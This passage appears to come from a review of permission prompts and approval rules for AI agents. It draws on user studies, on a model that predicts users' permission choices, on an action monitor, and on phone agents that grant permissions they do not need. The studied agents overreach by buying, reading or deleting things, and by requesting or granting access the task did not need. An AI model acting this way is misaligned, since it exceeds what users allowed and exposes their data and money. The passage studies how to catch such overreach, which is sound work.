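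Some approvals may have been what people wanted, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the user would have minded. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, participants with rules still approved 61% of the overreach that reached them, while participants who saw every action approved 32%. Participants had also answered questions about similar actions beforehand. They approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where they had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule.

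The way participants joined the study also complicates the result. Yan assigned the first participants at random, but only 16 of the 94 in the final analysis were in the group with rules. Nineteen more joined later, when new recruits could enter only that group. These later participants didn't create the result, because the difference from approving each action was even larger without them, at 25.0 points. The small size of the initial group is a more serious concern. If participants were equally likely to get each of the three designs, chance would almost never produce a group of 16. More people may therefore have abandoned the version with rules than the other versions, and those who finished may have been unusual.

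### Why these users refused more than the coding testers

The people who approved each action in Yan's simulated day refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's coding testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. One difference is that overreach was common in Yan's simulation, making up 7 of 18 actions, so participants soon learned that refusing was often right. In the earlier signal-detection example, an observer trying to make as few errors as possible would miss about 9% of targets when targets were that common, but 79% if only one item in 1,000 were a target.

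Yan's participants also had no other task to do. They were told to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the testers had a programming task to finish. The simulated day had at most 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue, and the prompts named purchases and messages instead of showing commands. Participants had also been warned, in questions they answered beforehand, that an assistant might buy or read things they hadn't requested.

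One difference works the other way, since a $12 insurance policy is much less alarming than a clearly dangerous command and we would expect people to refuse it less often. The comparison therefore can't establish that people without software backgrounds are more careful than programmers. The 60% would also be unlikely to last in real use, where people might see hundreds of harmless prompts between cases of overreach.

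### Predicting what the user would choose

If people won't commit to a rule, software could try to infer one from their earlier answers, as researchers have proposed for phone permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by studying what such a system would have to learn. They asked 205 Americans, recruited online, to "train" an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. Participants could always share a piece of data, share it once, refuse once, or never share it.

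Participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but 22% of requests about finance. Within a subject, their choices could also depend on how sensitive the data was. In travel, for example, they were less willing to let the assistant automatically fetch documents such as passport scans than to let it use their calendar.

In 5 of the 20 scenarios, the assistant also requested data the task didn't need. In these scenarios, 79% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% in the others, and 74% chose "always share" at least once, compared with 83%. Part of the fall in "always share" may reflect fewer chances to choose it, but this can't explain the rise in "never share". People apparently become stricter when they see an agent make mistakes, so rules they set before the first mistake may be too generous.

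Many participants didn't recognise the mistakes. They agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, some personal details, such as age and attitude to privacy, and suggestions based on what similar users chose. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, whereas always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time. For new users with no earlier decisions, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting "share".

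A product could let the predictor act only when it is confident and ask the user about the rest. With this restriction, the predictor's accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would get one or two wrong and leave 74 for the user. It was also least accurate where mistakes matter most. It was right about hobbies 100% of the time but about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused to share data that the user would have shared. This kind of error protects privacy but causes more false alarms.

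These results probably overstate the predictor's accuracy, because the test included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of participants' decisions were for one occasion only, and those are presumably the hardest to predict. Like a model that predicts phone permissions, the predictor would also copy users' careless choices. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only show that the user is tired.

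### What to put in a prompt and how much it should cover

For the auditor's invoices, a useful prompt would show that report.csv contains raw invoice rows, that the user asked for summary totals only, and that nobody can take the email back once it is sent. It would let the user approve this one message. The evidence is stronger for some of these elements than for others.

There is fairly good evidence for naming the consequence in the prompt. The volunteers approved far fewer malicious requests when they knew more about what the agent had done. Simpler wording alone may achieve little, since Chrome's plainer certificate warning hardly changed what people did until Google also changed the design. The results may differ because the volunteers got facts about the particular request, while Chrome's new text described a general danger more clearly. An agent could get such facts about a command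 by running it in isolation first, as Caper does for its automated reviewer.

Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, which they found was one of the things practitioners weigh. But a label may not be enough. Yan's prompts said that one action would "permanently" delete an old work timesheet, yet 35% of people who decided on each action individually allowed it, as did 59% of those who were asked because of rules they had set. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the question with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user would not have to answer each time, but this works only if someone is watching or the user can still undo the action later.

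Several findings support tying a permission request to the task. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from comparing actions with the user's restriction, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 38%, and its false-alert rate tripled to 12.5%. Participants in the data-sharing study were also much less likely to share unnecessary data when they understood that the task didn't need it. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that answer permission requests on phones, and told them to check whether the current task required the permission. Models that had been too permissive then granted far fewer needless permissions. Gemini and Qwen still granted most of the legitimate ones, but GPT and Doubao granted fewer of those too.

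An approval should also cover no more than the user has considered. At a minimum, the agent should ask again if the file or recipient changes after the user answers. Broader rules prevent more prompts, but as users of "Allow Always" and of rules for any Python command have found, they can cover actions nobody had in mind. Yan proposes that the software look for a pattern in repeated answers and suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one colleague while still asking about new recipients. The software could also show examples of what each option would cover before the user chooses. Someone about to choose "ask" for private information would then see that they will have to decide later, when they may be busier.

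Rules precise enough to be useful require more work from the software that applies them. Yan's system uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories. With a "never" rule in force, it would have failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7% of the tools the rule didn't cover. A user who had written a clear rule would still get some false alarms, and would have less reason to expect them than before writing it.
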